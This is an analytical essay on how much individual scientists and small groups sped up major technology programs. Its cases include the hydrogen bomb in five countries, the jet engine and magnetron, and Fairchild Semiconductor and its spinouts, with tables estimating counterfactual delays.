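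### Five countries, five intervals

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. It needs a fission bomb to start the fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

| Country | First fission test | First full thermonuclear test | Interval in years | People usually credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam |
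| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 | No agreed inventor |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | Michel Carayol |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | Yu Min |

The Soviet and British intervals depend on which test counts as the first hydrogen bomb. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) uses earlier tests, from August 1953 and May 1957, which shorten the intervals to about four years for the Soviet Union and four years seven months for Britain. The 1953 Soviet bomb did use fusion, but its design could not be scaled up to the power of the later weapons. Britain's May 1957 test fell well short of its intended power. Another British bomb from that spring, Orange Herald, was very probably just a large atomic bomb, according to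 *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* in the London Review of Books.

### Disputes over credit

In the United States, Teller had spent years on the Classical Super, a scheme that could not work. Early in 1951 Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, proposed a different approach, and Teller found a better way to carry it out. Wellerstein writes on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the real breakthrough was abandoning the old scheme. Ulam later insisted that his original version would also have worked to some degree.

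In 1952, the physicist Hans Bethe described the discovery behind the hydrogen bomb as accidental. Teller disagreed, saying that someone could well have reached it by modifying earlier ideas. He wanted to warn that the Soviet Union might be ahead, but he was also arguing that the bomb did not depend on him.

Sakharov, a young physicist who later became a famous dissident, designed the 1953 Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists call the idea behind the 1955 bomb the "Third Idea", and Sakharov recalled that several people, including Zeldovich, reached it at about the same time. The angrier dispute in Russia is between the scientists and the intelligence services, as it is over the first atomic bomb.

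The French dispute is more personal. The government brought the physicist Robert Dautray into the program in May 1967, and The National Interest's *The Story of How France Built Nuclear Weapons* says that he led the work. Pierre Billaud, who had directed the French weapon design centre at Limeil, near Paris, says that Carayol had found the solution a month before Dautray arrived and that Dautray said nothing in the important meetings. According to Billaud, Dautray later used his contacts with the minister's staff to present himself as the bomb's father.

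Billaud had his own claim to defend, because he believed one of his ideas had prepared the way for Carayol's. But he admits that he reacted coolly when he first saw Carayol's design, and two colleagues who took part in the work also credit Carayol.

### Discovery, existence proof, hint or theft

The duplication test works only if the rivals were independent. A country can discover how to build a hydrogen bomb for itself, or it can steal the answer. It can also receive a hint, or have an existence proof, meaning the knowledge that someone else's bomb has worked. Most of the five had more than one of these:

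| Country | Own discovery | Existence proof | Hint | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Early 1951 | None | None | None |
| Soviet Union | Early 1954 | American tests | Public remarks in 1945 | Early American ideas that did not work |
| Britain | Probably | American and Soviet tests | Possibly, from fallout | None known |
| China | Late 1965, by Chinese accounts | Tests by three countries | Unclear | None established |
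| France | April 1967 | Tests by three countries | From Britain, September 1967 | A magazine alleged it in 1996 |

Only the United States developed a hydrogen bomb without another country's test to show that one was possible. When the British government decided to build one in June 1954, both superpowers had already tested weapons that used fusion. The British route is difficult to trace because the government kept the details secret for decades.

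The Soviet Union received a hint about the hydrogen bomb before anyone had a working design. On 19 October 1945, The Times of London reported a speech by Oliphant, who had carried the British findings to America in 1941. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, he said a bomb 100 times more powerful than those dropped on Japan was possible. Soviet intelligence was already collecting information on the American work.

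### The Fuchs–von Neumann patent

In April 1946, at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and John von Neumann applied for a secret patent on a way of starting a fusion explosion. Von Neumann was a fierce anti-communist and did not know that Fuchs was a Soviet spy. Fuchs gave the contents of the application to Soviet intelligence in March 1948.

The application almost certainly did not give the Soviet Union the hydrogen bomb. Historians have asked whether it did because it contained an idea that later became part of the Teller–Ulam design. Fuchs and von Neumann had used the idea in a scheme to improve the Classical Super, and Wellerstein points out that the scheme would have failed. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet scientists did not understand what else the idea could do. Teller and Ulam did not understand this either until about March 1951.

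Soviet scientists continued to work on their own version of the Classical Super until early 1954. Holloway's source is German Goncharov, a veteran of the Soviet weapons laboratory who used Russian archives closed to foreigners. Their continued work largely confirms Bethe's 1952 argument that anyone who relied on Fuchs's information would repeat the American failure.

Wellerstein nevertheless thinks the patent mattered a great deal, because it convinced Soviet leaders that the Americans were making serious progress. Kurchatov and Vannikov used the material to propose a full program in 1948, before the Soviet Union had tested even a fission bomb. The theft therefore got Soviet scientists working on the problem early, but on the wrong design, so it may have saved them no time.

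### Could they have read the answer in the fallout?

An open-air nuclear test scatters radioactive debris around the world, and a rival who collects it can learn something about the bomb. Some American writers have suggested that Soviet scientists discovered the secret of the hydrogen bomb this way after the American test of November 1952. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow to look for debris, but a chemist poured the sample down the drain.

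Holloway cites Goncharov's evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the test. The dates support this, because the designers kept working on their existing design for more than a year afterwards. They knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but did not yet know that this design could not work.

France had no means of analysing other countries' fallout, which Billaud regretted. The Americans, British and Soviets analysed French fallout and could tell that France was making little progress.

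### The British hint to France

In early April 1967 Carayol wrote a very short paper describing a workable design. He was a reserved man and did nothing to promote the design. His superior, Luc Dagens, told Billaud that it must work but carried on with his own designs. Early that September, at a meeting of about twenty scientists, the head of research scheduled one test of Carayol's design and two of Dagens's for the following summer.

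Meanwhile Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research, had approached the French military attaché in London at embassy parties. On 19 September the attaché brought a brief technical message from Cook to Paris. One of the four men who discussed it saw at once that it matched Carayol's paper. Two days later the program switched to Carayol's design, but kept a device of another kind as a backup in case the British were misleading them.

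Billaud and Journé have almost no doubt that Cook acted with official approval, because Britain wanted to join the Common Market and President Charles de Gaulle was keeping it out. In 1996 the magazine Le Nouvel Observateur ran an article headlined "How France Stole the Secret of the H-Bomb", although "stole" hardly fits if Cook volunteered the information. Billaud responded with his own account later that year.

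Billaud estimates that the hint saved one or two months, since Carayol's design was already on the test schedule and calculations would soon have shown that Dagens's designs were inefficient. He had an interest in keeping the figure low, and he assumes that colleagues who had neglected the design for five months would now have moved quickly. Even a two-month delay might have mattered, because De Gaulle wanted a test by the end of 1968 and France tested its bombs in the Pacific in seasonal campaigns, so missing a season could have meant a much longer wait.

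Carayol already had the idea, but the hint gave the French program a reason to take him seriously. As Merton pointed out about duplicate discoveries, people often overlook an idea the first time and are more likely to notice it when they hear it from a second source.

### Why was China fast and France slow?

The time from a workable idea for a hydrogen bomb to a full test was about 20 months in the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 16 in France, the four countries where the idea can be dated. All four already had test sites and plants making fissile material, whereas the first atomic bomb programs had good designs before they had the factories. The timing of the hydrogen bomb therefore depended mainly on when a few people had the right idea, which in turn depended a good deal on whether their government had asked them to look for it.

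The French government was slow to make the hydrogen bomb a priority. According to Billaud and Journé, the defence ministry steadfastly refused to fund thermonuclear research because it wanted simpler warheads sooner and worried about the cost. In 1962, when a minister suggested 1970 for a first test, de Gaulle replied that such things take a lot of time. By January 1966 he had realised that China might test a hydrogen bomb before France did, and he demanded a test by 1968 at the latest. Carayol wrote his paper 15 months later. He had worked at Limeil since 1962, so France had the person it needed for years before it gave the problem priority.

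De Gaulle's pressure also did harm. Billaud lost his post as director of Limeil in March 1966, and his successor knew little nuclear physics. The next year the program got a new head of research who also knew little nuclear physics and took five months to find his bearings. The discovery came after the pressure began, following years of slow progress without it, although Billaud argues that nobody can make a discovery under that kind of threat. The dismissals may have done more harm than the threat by delaying recognition of Carayol's idea, because the managers above him could not judge it.

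The 2.7 years between China's first fission test and its first hydrogen bomb test understate how long the work took. Chinese theorists began studying the hydrogen bomb around the end of 1960, nearly four years before the fission test, so the full effort lasted about six and a half years. China saved time by working on both bombs at once, while France largely finished its fission bomb before funding a hydrogen bomb. Yu Min, who had never studied abroad, led the group that found a workable approach in Shanghai in late 1965. His success is evidence against the idea that the work required someone trained at one of the older weapons laboratories, though there is little evidence about what China knew of foreign designs.

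Teller and Ulam were therefore not indispensable to the hydrogen bomb, but without them the United States might have waited roughly three years longer for the idea. Soviet physicists as good as Sakharov and Zeldovich reached it about three years after Teller and Ulam, and for over a year of that time they knew that the Americans had succeeded. The American delay could have been shorter, because Los Alamos had other able people and might have abandoned the Classical Super sooner.

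### The jet engine and the cavity magnetron

Two inventors can develop the same technology at about the same time but put it to use at different times. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) includes the jet engine among its examples of parallel invention. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent in 1930, but the Air Ministry was not interested and he let the patent lapse in 1935. Hans von Ohain, a German physicist, started later but found a backer more quickly, the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel. Both men had experimental engines running in 1937, but von Ohain's engine powered an aircraft in August 1939 and Whittle's did not until May 1941.

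The two jet engines may not have been invented completely independently, because Britain had published Whittle's patent and German engineers could read it. But access to the patent doesn't explain why the German engine flew first. Heinkel gave von Ohain money and a workshop, while Whittle was short of both for years.

Germany flew a jet before Britain did, but both countries brought jet fighters into service in the summer of 1944. Germany built about 1,400 Messerschmitt Me 262s, but many of them never fought. Their engines, designed by a team at Junkers rather than by von Ohain, wore out quickly. Britain had only a few Meteors, which it first used against flying bombs.

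The cavity magnetron produces powerful short-wavelength radio waves. It made radar small enough to fit in an aircraft and precise enough to find a surfaced submarine. John Randall and Harry Boot built theirs in February 1940 at the University of Birmingham, in Oliphant's department, a few weeks before Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum there. Soviet engineers made a similar device in the late 1930s and published a description in 1940. Japanese engineers had one by 1939.

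Neither the Soviet Union nor Japan built magnetron radar on anything like the Allied scale. Britain took a magnetron to the United States in September 1940 and shared the design. American firms were soon making it in quantity, while a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed radar sets to use it. Germany recovered a magnetron from a British bomber that crashed near Rotterdam in February 1943. German engineers copied it within months, but few radars based on it reached their forces before the war ended.

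## Shockley, Fairchild and the first semiconductor spinouts

In September 1957 eight scientists and engineers left William Shockley's laboratory in California and founded a rival, Fairchild Semiconductor, a few miles away. Their move is a cleaner test of whether a team's abilities transfer with its people than that of the German rocket engineers, because the eight took no hardware or drawings and stayed in the same valley. They worked for private companies throughout, although the American government bought much of what they made.

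### The transistor and its inventor's own firm

A transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a larger current, so it can amplify a signal or act as a switch. Earlier equipment did this with vacuum tubes, which were bulky and often burned out. Transistors are made of a semiconductor such as germanium or silicon, with traces of other elements that control how current flows through each region. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first one in December 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T. Within weeks their colleague William Shockley had worked out a more practical kind, and the three shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics.

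Shockley left Bell Labs in 1955 and the next year opened his own laboratory in Mountain View, south of San Francisco, with money from the instrument maker Arnold Beckman. His former colleagues would not follow him, so he hired talented young people and trained them to work with silicon. Laws (2017), in *Fairchild Semiconductor*, describes his management as paranoid and abrasive. Shockley also put much of the laboratory's effort into a new kind of switch, the four-layer diode, although several of his staff wanted to make silicon transistors. In 1957 they asked Beckman to put someone else in charge. When that failed, eight of them left: Robert Noyce, Gordon Moore, Jean Hoerni, Jay Last, Eugene Kleiner, Sheldon Roberts, Victor Grinich and Julius Blank.

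Arthur Rock, a New York banker, tried more than 30 companies before he found the eight founders a backer, according to Nuttall's *Silicon Valley's founding fathers*. Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast maker of aerial cameras, lent them about $1.4 million in return for the right to buy the new firm for $3 million. It bought the firm in 1959. The eight moved into an empty building in October 1957, the month the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. By the following summer they had a silicon transistor that Last says "scooped the industry". A former foreman recalled that most of the workers they hired came from the local canning industry and had never worked with semiconductors, so the know-how must have come almost entirely from the founders.

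Shockley's laboratory never became an important manufacturer, even though he had a Nobel Prize, a patient investor and, for over a year, the eight people who then succeeded without him at Fairchild. Beckman sold the laboratory in 1960. Shockley had chosen the eight and taught them much of what they knew about silicon, so his knowledge contributed to Fairchild, but they changed the management and the product.

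### Hoerni's planar process

Fairchild's first transistors were tiny flat-topped mounds of silicon. The boundaries between their regions were exposed at the sides, where a speck of dust or metal could ruin the device. A layer of silicon dioxide, a kind of glass, formed on the silicon during manufacture, and engineers normally removed it because they thought it was dirty.

Hoerni proposed leaving the oxide in place and making the transistor underneath it. In his method, workers coat the oxide with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, and etch small windows in the oxide according to the pattern. They then let other elements spread into the silicon through the windows. The finished transistor is flat, hence the name "planar", and the oxide still covers its sensitive boundaries. Fairchild had the method working in 1959.

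The planar process made transistors more reliable. It also made them cheaper, because workers could print many at once on a slice of silicon. The Computer History Museum describes this as a change from handcrafting to a kind of printing. By the end of 1961, Fairchild was the largest American producer of high-performance silicon transistors, according to Laws.

### Two integrated circuits and a third patent

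An integrated circuit, or microchip, combines transistors and other components in a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments, demonstrated a working one in September 1958. He had connected its parts by hand with fine gold wires, a method that would have been impractical for a circuit with hundreds of parts.

In January 1959 Noyce saw that Hoerni's oxide could solve this problem. Because the oxide is an insulator, a manufacturer can lay aluminium strips over it that touch the silicon only through small openings, so the wiring becomes one more printing step. But Noyce had only described the idea in his notebook, while Kilby had a working circuit.

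Printed wiring also did not stop current from leaking between neighbouring parts through the silicon they shared. In April 1959, Kurt Lehovec, a physicist at Sprague Electric in Massachusetts, applied for a patent on separating the parts with boundaries inside the silicon that block current. Fairchild's commercial circuits came to rely on the same principle.

| Inventor | Date | Contribution | What it lacked |
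|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Kilby, Texas Instruments | September 1958 | A working circuit in one piece of germanium | A practical way to connect the parts |
| Robert Noyce, Fairchild | January 1959 | Metal connections printed over the oxide | A working example, which Fairchild built in 1960 |
| Kurt Lehovec, Sprague Electric | April 1959 | Barriers that keep the parts electrically separate | A way to connect the parts |

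Last led the team that turned Noyce's idea into a product. Fairchild began selling its first integrated circuit, which had four transistors and five resistors, in March 1961, more than two years after the notebook entry.

The two firms fought over the patents for years, but in 1966 they agreed to license them to each other. An appeals court decided for Noyce in 1969, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, though Laws writes that it ruled for Fairchild. Kilby received a Nobel Prize in 2000, ten years after Noyce's death.

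By the duplication test, neither man was indispensable to the idea of an integrated circuit, since they reached it about four months apart, much as Merton would have expected. Hoerni looks harder to replace, because Texas Instruments adopted his planar process for its own circuits and, according to Laws, all the major manufacturers licensed it.

Even so, someone else might soon have developed a planar process without Hoerni. Researchers at Bell Labs had already used oxide to control where other elements entered the silicon, and in 1959 Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng, also at Bell Labs, invented a transistor that depends on an oxide layer. A delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess.

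### From Fairchild to Intel

The first people left Fairchild in 1959, when the manager the founders had hired to run the firm took several colleagues to start Rheem Semiconductor. In 1961 Hoerni, Last, Kleiner and Roberts set up Amelco to make integrated circuits for military and aerospace use. The same year, other employees founded Signetics, the first company to make only integrated circuits.

The most damaging departures began in 1967, when Charles Sporck, Fairchild's general manager, left with a group of senior staff to rebuild National Semiconductor, a struggling Connecticut firm, in California. Noyce and Moore left in 1968 to found Intel and took Andy Grove, its future chief executive, with them. By the end of 1969 none of the eight founders remained at Fairchild.

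Money was one reason people left. The parent company spent the semiconductor division's profits on unsuccessful ventures elsewhere, and it offered stock options only after its share price had risen so high that they were worth little. Murray Siegel, the first person the founders hired, told Nuttall, "You were better off out of the door and into a start-up". Moore recalled in 2016 that people also left because of new product ideas, each of which seemed to lead to several new firms.

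### How many companies did Fairchild produce?

The answer depends on what one counts as a descendant:

| Source of the count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist Don Hoefler, 1968, cited by Laws | 15 | Local semiconductor companies traced to Fairchild |
| Klepper, up to 1986 | 24 | Semiconductor firms whose main founder came from Fairchild |
| Nuttall, 2007 | 65 | "Fairchildren", without a definition |
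| Industry chart of 1986, cited by the Computer History Museum | 126 | Semiconductor companies traced to Fairchild |
| Endeavor Insight, 2014, cited by the Computer History Museum | 92 | Public technology companies in the San Francisco area, worth about $2.1 trillion |

The economist Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, worked partly from the same family tree as the 1986 chart. The museum says the chart's companies trace "directly" to Fairchild, but his much lower figure suggests that most of them were spinouts of spinouts. (Laws gives the chart's total as 125.)

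The trillion-dollar figure uses a much looser definition of descent. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchildren* includes the software company Oracle, most of whose founders came from the tape-recorder maker Ampex. Oracle is linked to Fairchild because it received money from Sequoia Capital, an investment firm started by a former Fairchild employee, and later bought Sun Microsystems, whose founders came from Stanford and Berkeley.

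A family tree like this credits Fairchild's founders with the work of everyone who came after them. By the same logic, Shockley should get the credit for all of it, even though his own firm failed, because he brought the eight together. The tree also doesn't show what would have happened without Fairchild. Hewlett-Packard, Varian and other electronics firms were already in the area, and some of the people on the tree would have started companies anyway.

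### Why spinouts of leading firms did better

Klepper provides better evidence of what people took with them. He studied which of 623 companies that began making integrated circuits between 1965 and 1987 survived and grew. Spinouts of top-20 firms did best, and in any given year they were about 84 percent less likely than other entrants to stop making the circuits.

That figure is probably too high. Klepper could consistently identify such parents only for spinouts big enough to appear on a consulting firm's sales lists, and big firms tend to last longer whatever their origins. He acknowledges this bias.

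His explanation is that founders carry their old employer's abilities with them. Fairchild led in monolithic circuits, which put the whole circuit on one chip as Noyce had proposed. Among new entrants in Silicon Valley, 92 percent made monolithic circuits from the start, compared with 47 percent elsewhere. Only 13 percent of all the firms that began without monolithic circuits ever added them. This low rate fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since every major manufacturer could license the planar process.

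But Klepper's data cannot separate what the founders had learned from how able they already were. Leading firms can hire the best people, who might have built good companies after working anywhere.

Location seems to have mattered less for survival than people often think. Once Klepper accounted for a firm's parentage, companies in Silicon Valley lasted no longer than companies elsewhere. He found a similar pattern in the early car industry, where Olds Motor Works produced several of Detroit's leading firms.

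However, Klepper found that, even after adjusting for the parent firms' market shares, companies in the Valley produced spinouts about five times as often as companies elsewhere, or a little over twice as often with Fairchild excluded. One possible reason is that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor. *Spinoffs and the Mobility of U.S. Merchant Semiconductor Inventors* suggests that the process was also self-reinforcing, because new spinouts encouraged inventors to change employers even before the industry had gathered in the Valley.

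Texas Instruments had a larger market share than Fairchild, and Kilby worked there, yet only 3 of its spinouts reached the sales lists, compared with 14 of Fairchild's. This suggests that a brilliant early firm is not enough to start a cluster. Klepper points to the turmoil at Fairchild, where distant owners who knew little about semiconductors turned down ideas that their engineers believed in. Bad management may have contributed as much as talent to the creation of Fairchild's spinouts.

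### What Bell Labs shared

The eight founders could start their company more easily because AT&T had licensed the transistor to other firms. In January 1949 the government sued to break up the telephone monopoly, and AT&T's managers became reluctant to charge high prices for the invention. In April 1952 Bell Labs held a nine-day course for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies. Kilby attended for his employer at the time, Centralab. Over 30 companies then bought licences, each paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties.

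Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, measured the effect of Bell's licensing by comparing how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents and similar patents from other companies. They found that the licensing raised citations by about 135 percent. They doubt that Kilby would have invented the integrated circuit as early as he did without the licensing, although they expect that someone would have eventually.

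The study also provides evidence on the extent to which know-how depends on in-person teaching. Companies that sent people to Bell's courses increased their inventing the most relative to their earlier output, but most of the total increase came from inventors who had not attended. Bell had also published the course material, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook", so those inventors may have learned some of it by reading. The result is less certain than it looks because nothing else from the period resembles the transistor closely enough to serve as a comparison.

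In 1956 AT&T settled the lawsuit with a consent decree, an agreement enforced by a court. AT&T had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found that this increased later inventions based on Bell's patents by 17 percent over five years. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6 percent among large, old companies.

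The decree added little for the transistor itself. Nagler and colleagues found no further rise in citations when royalties fell to zero, probably because companies already had access on reasonable terms. The decree may have helped Fairchild more by barring AT&T from industries outside telecommunications, which kept Bell Labs, the best-equipped laboratory in the field, from competing for commercial customers.

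Moore called the lawsuit "one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry" and saw a direct link between Bell's licensing and Shockley's decision to start a firm.

### The government as customer

Early integrated circuits cost many times as much as the separate parts they replaced, but designers of missiles and spacecraft bought them to save weight, space and power. The Computer History Museum's *1962* describes a demonstration computer that Texas Instruments built for the Air Force in 1961, which used 587 integrated circuits in place of 8,500 separate components.

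In 1962 NASA chose Fairchild's integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computers, each of which needed about 4,000. The program used 200,000 at $20 to $30 each, or $4–6 million in all. The same year, Texas Instruments won a contract to design circuits for the Minuteman II missile's guidance system, and by 1965 Minuteman II had overtaken Apollo as the largest customer for integrated circuits. The researcher Anna Slomovic, quoted in FedTech (2018), credits these two decisions with moving integrated circuits into large-scale production.

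Estimates of the government's share of American purchases show how completely the industry depended on it at first:

| Year | Government share of integrated circuit purchases |
|---|---|
| 1962 | About 100% |
| 1963 | 85% (doubtful) |
| 1964 | 85% |
| 1965 | 72% |
| 1972 | 42% |

The figures for 1962, 1965 and 1972 come from FAB's *The Pentagon's Chip*, a popular account. Those for 1963 and 1964 are less reliable because they come from a post in an online forum thread, *Elon Musk's Martian Fantasy*. Two identical numbers in the middle of a steady fall look like a copying error, and the true share in 1963 was probably higher.

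FedTech also repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60 percent of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s. The figure cannot be right for 1965 if Minuteman II was the larger customer by then, but it may be right for an earlier year.

The orders of 1962 came too late to explain the inventions of 1959, but military needs had influenced those inventions in a more general way. The first Minuteman required transistors that almost never failed, which gave Fairchild a strong reason to develop Hoerni's process. Direct research funding seems to have mattered less than the prospect of sales. Noyce wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million from the government had led to about $100 million of research, and that companies had paid for most of it themselves.

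Demand was the bottleneck in the early 1960s. By March 1961 Fairchild had a circuit to sell, but almost nobody outside the government could justify the price. Without Apollo and Minuteman, manufacturers would have had much less practice at making circuits, and prices would have fallen more slowly. That might have delayed cheap commercial chips by several years, longer than the likely delay from losing either Kilby or Noyce.

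### What happened to the firms they left

Fairchild kept growing through its early departures. It lost half its founders in 1961, yet within ten years of its start it had 11,000 employees, and Klepper's figures show its market share still rising in 1966. The later departures coincided with its decline:

| Share of American semiconductor sales | 1960 | 1966 | 1975 | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
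| Fairchild | 5% | 13% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Intel, National, Signetics and AMD combined | – | – | 24% | 32% | 32% |
| Texas Instruments | 20% | 17% | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| Motorola | 5% | 12% | 8% | 11% | 13% |

AMD was another Fairchild spinout, founded in 1969. Klepper took the 1960s figures from a different source than the later ones, so small changes between 1966 and 1975 may mean little.

The founders left in 1968 partly because of Fairchild's problems. In late 1967 the division had lost money for the first time since its start-up phase, after an industry downturn and the loss of customers to Texas Instruments. Moore blamed distant owners and "a tremendous number of mistakes", some of them his own. But Sporck's group had left earlier in 1967, so departures may already have contributed to the division's problems.

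In 1968 Fairchild hired Lester Hogan and a team of executives from Motorola to replace its own leaders. They increased its revenue but did not restore its profits or its position. Motorola also lost ground at first after they left, but it had passed Fairchild by 1980. An experienced team was evidently not enough to rescue a company whose best engineers were leaving. In 1987 National, the firm Sporck had rebuilt, bought what remained of Fairchild.

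The industry as a whole gained from the departures. In 1980 the four spinouts had more than twice the market share that Fairchild ever reached. Some of that share came at Fairchild's expense, and other firms would have taken part of the rest without them, but the spinouts also made products that Fairchild had neglected.

Computer memory is the best example. Robert Norman, a Fairchild engineer, filed an early patent on using chips to store data, and Moore at first dismissed the idea as "economically ridiculous". He had changed his mind by 1963, and Fairchild's researchers went on to develop much of the technology that memory chips needed. Yet Fairchild never turned this work into a strong market position, while Intel did so using a process that Fairchild had pioneered. The same people had the knowledge when they worked at Fairchild, but at Intel they could decide what to build with it.

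## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The engineers who left Fairchild for Intel, von Braun's group in Texas, and Carayol in France all had the knowledge before they had the chance to use it. A comparison of the cases therefore has to include what else each program needed before it could go ahead, as well as who was in it.

The last two columns of the table give the counterfactual delay in each case and how certain that estimate is. High confidence means known dates nearly determine the delay. Medium confidence means the estimate also depends on one or two assumptions about the schedule, and low confidence means it is mostly a guess about what other people would have done.

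| Case | Core group | Total effort | Bottleneck | Gained or lost | Best estimate of delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, getting started | About a dozen advocates | 125,310 workers at the peak; $1.9 billion | Government approval | A bomb before the war ended | Up to a year or more without the British | Low |
| American atomic bomb, implosion design | Leaders of the implosion work at Los Alamos | Same program | Plutonium, then the laboratory's own work | A way to use Hanford's plutonium | Three weeks to the first explosion | High |
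| German uranium project | About 70 scientists | About 10 million marks | No decision to build an industry | No bomb and no working reactor | Little or none from Bothe's graphite error | Medium |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Kurchatov, Khariton and a few others who saw the intelligence | More than 600,000 people in 1951 | Uranium, then plants | A test in 1949 | Up to about a year without espionage | Medium |
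| Paperclip | Von Braun's group of about 127 | About 400,000 people on Apollo | Money and permission until 1957 | The first American satellite; help with the Saturn V | Six weeks for the satellite; one or two years for the Moon landing | High for the satellite, low for the landing |
| Captured specialists, uranium | Riehl and 14 German specialists | Part of the Soviet atomic program | Uranium metal | Reactor fuel | Some months | Medium |
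| Captured specialists, rockets | Gröttrup's group of more than 170 | No reliable total | Permission to build its designs | Help with copying the V-2 | No sign of a delay to the R-7 | Medium |
| Soviet Moon landing | Korolev | 4.5 billion rubles | The N-1 rocket and money | No landing | Too little to change who landed first | High |
| Hydrogen bomb | A few theorists in each country | Bomb plants and test sites that already existed | A workable idea | An American test in 1952 | Roughly three years without Teller and Ulam | Medium |
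| Early microchips | Fairchild's eight founders | 11,000 employees within ten years | Customers | The planar process and printed wiring | One to three years without Hoerni | Low |

None of the estimated delays is much longer than three years, and several are only weeks or months. They look larger compared with the length of the programs. A year is about a quarter of the time that the American and Soviet atomic programs each took from high-level commitment to the first test. A delay of one or two years would have added 12 to 24 percent to the time between Kennedy's speech and Apollo 11. Losing Teller and Ulam might have added about 40 percent to the time between the first American atomic test and the first full thermonuclear one.

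The core group's share of the staff is a poor guide to its effect, and what held the program back is a better one. The German physicists made up almost their whole program and produced the least. Among estimates above low confidence, the longest delay is for the hydrogen bomb, where the factories were ready but the program still needed an idea.

### From the first idea to mass production

Small groups had great influence before the programs grew large, when a short memorandum could help start a program. But a calculation could advance work on a bomb only if someone who controlled funding acted on it, and both Briggs and Carayol's managers were slow to act.

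Small groups can influence a government by persuading it that a technology is possible, but mainly in the first country to build it. After Hiroshima, nobody had to make the case to Stalin that an atomic bomb was possible, as Szilard, Oliphant and Bush had done in Washington. Still, the bombing did not show Soviet physicists how to build a hydrogen bomb.

A few people also had great influence over the choice of design, and their decisions both saved and lost time. Neddermeyer's persistence gave Los Alamos a head start on implosion. Teller, however, spent years on a hydrogen bomb that could not work, Shockley put his laboratory's effort into the wrong device, and Korolev chose a rocket whose 30 engines he could not test together. Anyone who counts only the good decisions will overrate the experts. Money can also make the choice less important, as when Groves built three kinds of enrichment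 plant.

Experts had less effect on the schedule once construction began. Wellerstein separates spending on plant, which probably means construction and other one-off purchases, from spending on operations. Plant accounted for 89 percent of spending at K-25 and 87 percent at Hanford, but only half at Los Alamos. He repeats a story that Bohr, on seeing Los Alamos, reminded Teller of his own warning that a bomb would require turning the whole country into a factory. The Soviet program supports Bohr's view, since even with the American design it took as long as the American program to get from a first reactor to a test.

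Even so, experts sometimes mattered a great deal in production. Wheeler explained why a production reactor had shut itself down, and Riehl's group showed a Soviet factory how to make pure uranium metal. In both cases the factory lacked a method. When the method was known and a program needed only more ore or concrete, as the Soviet program did for years, another brilliant physicist could do little to speed up the work.

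The semiconductor case fits this pattern least well. Hoerni's most important invention was a way of manufacturing transistors, so the core group had its largest effect on production, where the pattern predicts the smallest effect. The industry then had to wait for customers to appear rather than for plants to be built.

Von Braun's group is also an awkward case. In 1942, while working for Germany, it showed that a long-range rocket was possible. Its main contribution to Apollo was probably testing and supervision, while outsiders made several of the main choices about how to reach the Moon.

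We can't use the German uranium project to settle the question of early influence, because nobody there wrote a memorandum like the British one for the army to accept or ignore.

### Scientists and organisers

Groves and Beria were organisers rather than scientists, and by the 1960s Korolev spent much of his time securing money and cooperation for his engineers. An organiser can speed up any part of a program, by getting steel to a building site or settling a dispute between two suppliers as well as by hurrying a design. Most of the programs spent years waiting for something other than a design, so the best organisers plausibly saved more time than the best scientists.

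It is much harder to show that these particular organisers were necessary, because Groves and Beria each gained exceptional resources almost as soon as they took over. Mueller's contribution is easier to separate from the effect of resources, because NASA already had the money and staff when he ordered test flights of the complete Saturn V.

Korolev had less formal power than Groves or Beria and relied on personal ties that Mishin could not inherit. A successor to Groves would at least have kept the project's priority for scarce materials. Losing an organiser probably does the most harm when his authority is personal.

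### What happens when universities lose scientists

These cases are few and famous, and in most of them several things changed at once. Economists have tried to avoid these problems by studying large numbers of scientists who left their posts for reasons unrelated to the progress of their research.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the Nazi dismissals of scientists and the Allied bombing of buildings affected German universities. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much output normally varies. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital, such as buildings, lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations. Only the loss of scientists did lasting damage.

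Waldinger's finding doesn't contradict the importance of factories in the atomic programs, because academic research and the atomic programs had different bottlenecks. A mathematician can write papers in a borrowed room, but enriching uranium required factories. Waldinger also measured how much research a department produced, not how long it took to finish one large project.

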